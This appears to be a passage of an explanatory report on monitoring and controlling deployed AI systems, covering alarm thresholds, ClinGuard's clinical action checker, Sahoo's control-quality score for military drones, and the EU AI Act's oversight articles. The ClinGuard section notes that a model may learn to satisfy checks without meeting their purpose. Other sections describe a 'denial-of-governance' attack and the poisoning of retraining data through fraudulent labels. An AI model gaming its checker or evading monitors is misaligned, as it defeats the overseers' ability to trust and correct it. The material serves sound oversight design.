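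The time available also determines whether a person can help. The payroll fault caused about five wrong declines an hour, so about 11 more would occur if an analyst took two hours to find the cause. Uber's test car detected the imminent collision in Tempe 1.2 seconds before impact. With so little time, the response has to be automatic, and engineers have to choose it in advance.

A limit on permanent actions can reduce harm even when no alarm sounds. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes such a limit for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 for a fully reversible one, such as reading a database, to 1 for a permanent one, such as authorising the release of a weapon. The agent adds up the scores and must ask for permission when the total reaches a limit its commander has set. The lender could similarly cap the money its system pays out each day without human approval,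 which would limit the loss from a sudden fraud that every monitor missed.

### When halting is dangerous

For a moving vehicle, switching off the automation can be worse than leaving it on. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice on the plane's airspeed sensors caused the autopilot to disengage. The pilots, who had not been trained enough for this situation, failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A self-driving car needs a safe way to stop, such as pulling over, because braking to a halt in a fast lane could cause a crash.

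Hospitals can't simply stop work when an alarm sounds. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks actions proposed by an AI assistant, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. If the software can't verify which version of the rules applies, or can't write to its log, it authorises nothing. This prevents unchecked actions, but a fault in the software could delay patients' transfers. Wu and colleagues accept that hospitals would need a contingency plan.

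### Two thresholds and a second signal

Two thresholds let the lender respond mildly to weak evidence and save disruptive responses for strong evidence. It could keep its alarm limits of 650 and 750 approvals and add warning limits of 670 and 730. Under normal conditions, the daily count would fall outside the warning limits about once a month, and the analyst would then review a sample. If the true approval rate slipped to 67%, about half of all days would trigger a warning, but only 8% would trigger an alarm.

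The lender could also treat two consecutive warnings on the same side as an alarm. If days are independent, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 1,600 days. The lender would detect the slip to 67% after about six days on average, compared with twelve using the alarm limits alone.

A second signal can confirm an alarm without delay. Suppose two independent signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a fault. Requiring both to sound before acting cuts the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% but lowers the chance of detection to 81%. Acting when either sounds raises the chance of detection to 99% and the chance of a false alarm to nearly 10%.

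The second signal needs to come from different information. For example, a drop in the incomes reported by one supplier could help confirm a fall in approvals, but a rise in declines could not, because it usually accompanies that fall. The second signal must also be able to detect the fault. In the tests by Saeed and colleagues, only the mix of predicted labels revealed class-prior shift, so requiring confirmation from a confidence monitor would have suppressed all of those alarms. A sensible compromise is to review a sample when one signal raises an alarm, and to require confirmation only before a disruptive response that can safely wait.

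### Answering only the safer cases

Saeed and colleagues also tested a response they call SHIFT-JEV. After an alarm, the language model answers only cases whose estimated risk of error is below a stricter threshold. The lender would do this by widening the band of uncertain applications that it sends to staff.

The aim was to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers given. The table compares a system that uses one fixed threshold (first figure) with SHIFT-JEV (second figure) on 50 streams per task.

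| Task after the shift | Model | Cases answered (%) | Errors among answers (%) | Streams above the 10% target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Smaller | 18.2 / 9.2 | 27.3 / 9.9 | 98 / 44 |
| Exam questions | Larger | 66.5 / 59.3 | 16.0 / 12.5 | 100 / 84 |
| News with very uneven topics | Larger | 93.5 / 86.3 | 8.6 / 5.5 | 20 / 0 |
| Requests that often fit no category | Smaller | 14.0 / 4.6 | 7.2 / 8.6 | 20 / 38 |

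SHIFT-JEV helped most with the smaller model on exam questions, but it left more than 90% of them unanswered. The larger model was often confident when it was wrong, so a stricter limit on estimated risk removed too few of its errors.

The rise from 20% to 38% on the last task may be mostly due to the small number of cases answered. Each stream had 200 cases after the shift, and SHIFT-JEV answered only about nine of them, so a single mistake would exceed the 10% target. The fixed-threshold system answered about 28 and could make two mistakes without exceeding it. Even so, the stricter threshold didn't make the remaining answers safer.

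The alarm may not explain all of these differences, because the two systems also used different risk scores and different thresholds before the alarm. A later analysis by Saeed and colleagues suggests the simpler option of using the stricter threshold all the time. With the larger model, errors then exceeded the target in two of 27 tests instead of six. But the model answered only 85% of normal cases instead of 93%, a drop that an alarm-based rule is meant to avoid when nothing is wrong.

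### An alarm for too much agreement

In ClinGuard, a language model proposes an action and a separate, rule-based checker approves it, returns it for revision, or blocks it and alerts a person. Wu and colleagues treat both frequent and unusually rare disagreement between the two as warnings. If the checker starts approving everything, the model may have become very good, or it may have learned to satisfy the checks without meeting their purpose.

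ClinGuard monitors "consensus entropy". If a hospital calculated it from the share of proposals approved, for example, it would be 0.47 bits at 90% approval, 0.08 bits at 99% and zero at 100%. Entropy is also low when an assistant makes good proposals, so ClinGuard compares each hospital unit with its own baseline, recorded while the system drafts actions without carrying them out. An alarm sounds when entropy moves well away from that baseline, or when approvals reach 100% without a recent change in the rules.

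An alarm should reduce what the system may do on its own. At level 2, it can carry out low-risk administrative actions on its own. At level 1, a person must approve every action, and at level 0, the system only drafts them. An entropy alarm can lower the level automatically, but only a problem with an individual action, such as a failed delivery, can stop an action already under way.

Nobody has tested these automatic reductions in live care. In laboratory tests, Wu and colleagues inserted five kinds of fault into proposed actions, such as an invented policy number. The checker caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in artificial patient records and 87.4% of 500 in records from real patients. Those tests don't show whether the low-disagreement alarm works. The checker approved no transactions, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the approval rate never reached the suspicious level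 of 100%. Wu and colleagues plan a randomised trial at Duke Health in North Carolina.

### A score that limits military agents

Sahoo's military framework combines six measures, each from 0 to 1, into a control quality score. They are:

- how well the agent understands instructions
- how much corrections change its behaviour
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its budget for permanent actions remains
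- how recently it and the operator compared their understanding of the situation
- what share of a group of agents responds properly

The score is the lowest of the six, so good results on five can't hide a failure on one.

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operation |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | More frequent checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Hold position, with human authorisation for each action |
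| Below 0.2 | Preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agent enforces the tighter limits, so the agent can't override them. Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones that receive false sensor data. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64, then to 0.58 when one drone only partly obeys an order to ignore a false target. The commander resets that drone's beliefs and blocks the false source, and the score recovers to 0.86.

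The scenario and its numbers are invented, and Sahoo says the measures still need calibration. The scoring would also keep a drone from using its full budget for permanent actions. Once it has spent more than 40%, it scores below 0.6 even if nothing is wrong, and it may then take only reversible actions. In the scenario, 71% of the budget remains shortly before the end, so the final score of 0.86 is possible only if the commander adds to the budget, which isn't mentioned in the story.

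An enemy could also trigger the restrictions on purpose, for example by feeding in false data until the drones stop working independently. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random. The lender has the same weakness if anyone can make it halt by submitting enough strange applications.

### What the reviewer needs

An alert should show the analyst which statistic moved, by how much, and roughly when the change began. It should also include a sample of the affected cases and a list of recent changes to the model, data feeds, decision rules and logging software.

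The sample should come from the decisions that became more common. On the payroll Tuesday, about 130 of the 330 declines were wrong. A random sample of 20 declines would include about eight of the wrong ones, and almost always at least one. A random sample of 20 from all 1,000 decisions would include none of them about 6% of the time.

The analyst can then replay stored cases to check the system, and after that compare new inputs with the baseline for signs of a broken feed or a different group of applicants. If the system and the inputs both look normal, the remaining suspected cause is concept drift, and the analyst needs new labels.

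The European Data Protection Supervisor says that reviewers need time, training and the authority to overrule the system, as well as information. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into groups, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, targets for the number of notices led many employees to process them without proper review.

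Practice can help when real alarms are rare. The EDPS describes airport-style X-ray screening in which software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable times and tells operators immediately whether they caught them. The lender could do the same with test alarms, which would also show whether the alerts still reach someone.

### Retraining on suspect data

Retraining the model is a common response to drift, but after an attack it can prolong the damage. DDM, for example, would train the lender's new model on the roughly 240 cases saved since its warning. If an attack caused the warning, those cases would include the attacker's, and the new model could learn to approve similar ones. The attack would then keep working after the lender closed the fraudulent accounts. Adding data from the same period to the monitor's baseline would also make a repeat of the attack look normal.

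The lender should therefore set aside data from the suspect period, keep the last trusted model and record where each training example came from. Sahoo proposes similar records for military agents, so that when a source proves false, the operator can remove every belief that depends on it and rebuild them from approved sources.

Saeed and colleagues test each retrained model before using it. They keep an update only if it is significantly better than the current model on new cases set aside for testing and loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy on older tasks. Otherwise, they restore the old model. In all six runs, this test rejected an update made when nothing had changed. It also rejected an apparently useful update in all three runs with the larger model, because 80 test cases were too few to confirm a small gain.

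This test would not reliably stop an attack, because the new training and test cases come from the same batch. If fraudsters had supplied false labels for both, a model that learned those labels would appear to have improved, and its accuracy on older tasks might not fall. The lender would need some test cases labeled by a source the fraudsters couldn't influence, such as its own checks of applicants' identities.

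### Who may reset the alarm

Silencing an alarm, restoring the system's permissions and accepting a new baseline are separate decisions. The analyst on duty can silence the alarm once someone is investigating it. Restoring automatic declines should require evidence that the supplier has corrected the feed, and a second person should check that evidence. The EDPS recommends such double checks for critical decisions. The two reviews are more independent if each reviewer reaches a conclusion before seeing the other's.

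After the payroll fault, the lender should keep the old baseline, leave out the faulty days and reconsider the wrongly declined applications. A lasting but harmless change in applicants would justify a new baseline. ClinGuard's design sets a new baseline when the model, the rules or the care process changes. If staff override its checks too often, the hospital can test a different threshold without affecting live actions, but clinicians must review the results before the threshold takes effect.

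The manager responsible for loan volumes shouldn't be the only person who can reset the alarm, because every hour of restriction makes that manager's targets harder to meet. Sahoo requires a formal review whenever the control score falls below 0.6, even if the system recovers. The EDPS says a review of a missed alert should examine the alarm threshold and the number of alerts, not just blame the operator.

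### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. These duties would cover the lender if it operated in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to detect and address anomalies, override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

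A provider is a company that develops a system or places it on the market under its own name. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The amended *Article 72* also requires a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027. Financial institutions can build these duties into the monitoring they already do under EU financial law, if it gives equivalent protection.

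The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as the lender's, and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

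Neither article sets a numerical threshold for entropy, consistency, accuracy or false alarms. Providers and lenders must choose their own alarm thresholds and be able to justify them. Article 14 does require at least two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

A lender could have a stop button and a named reviewer and still have poor oversight. In a 2025 report that expressly offers no legal interpretation, the EDPS warns that ineffective oversight can create a "false sense of security" and let flawed systems continue under apparent human control. It calls for standard ways to measure whether reviewers detect and correct errors, and says that oversight can't make up for a system that is unreliable or violates people's rights.
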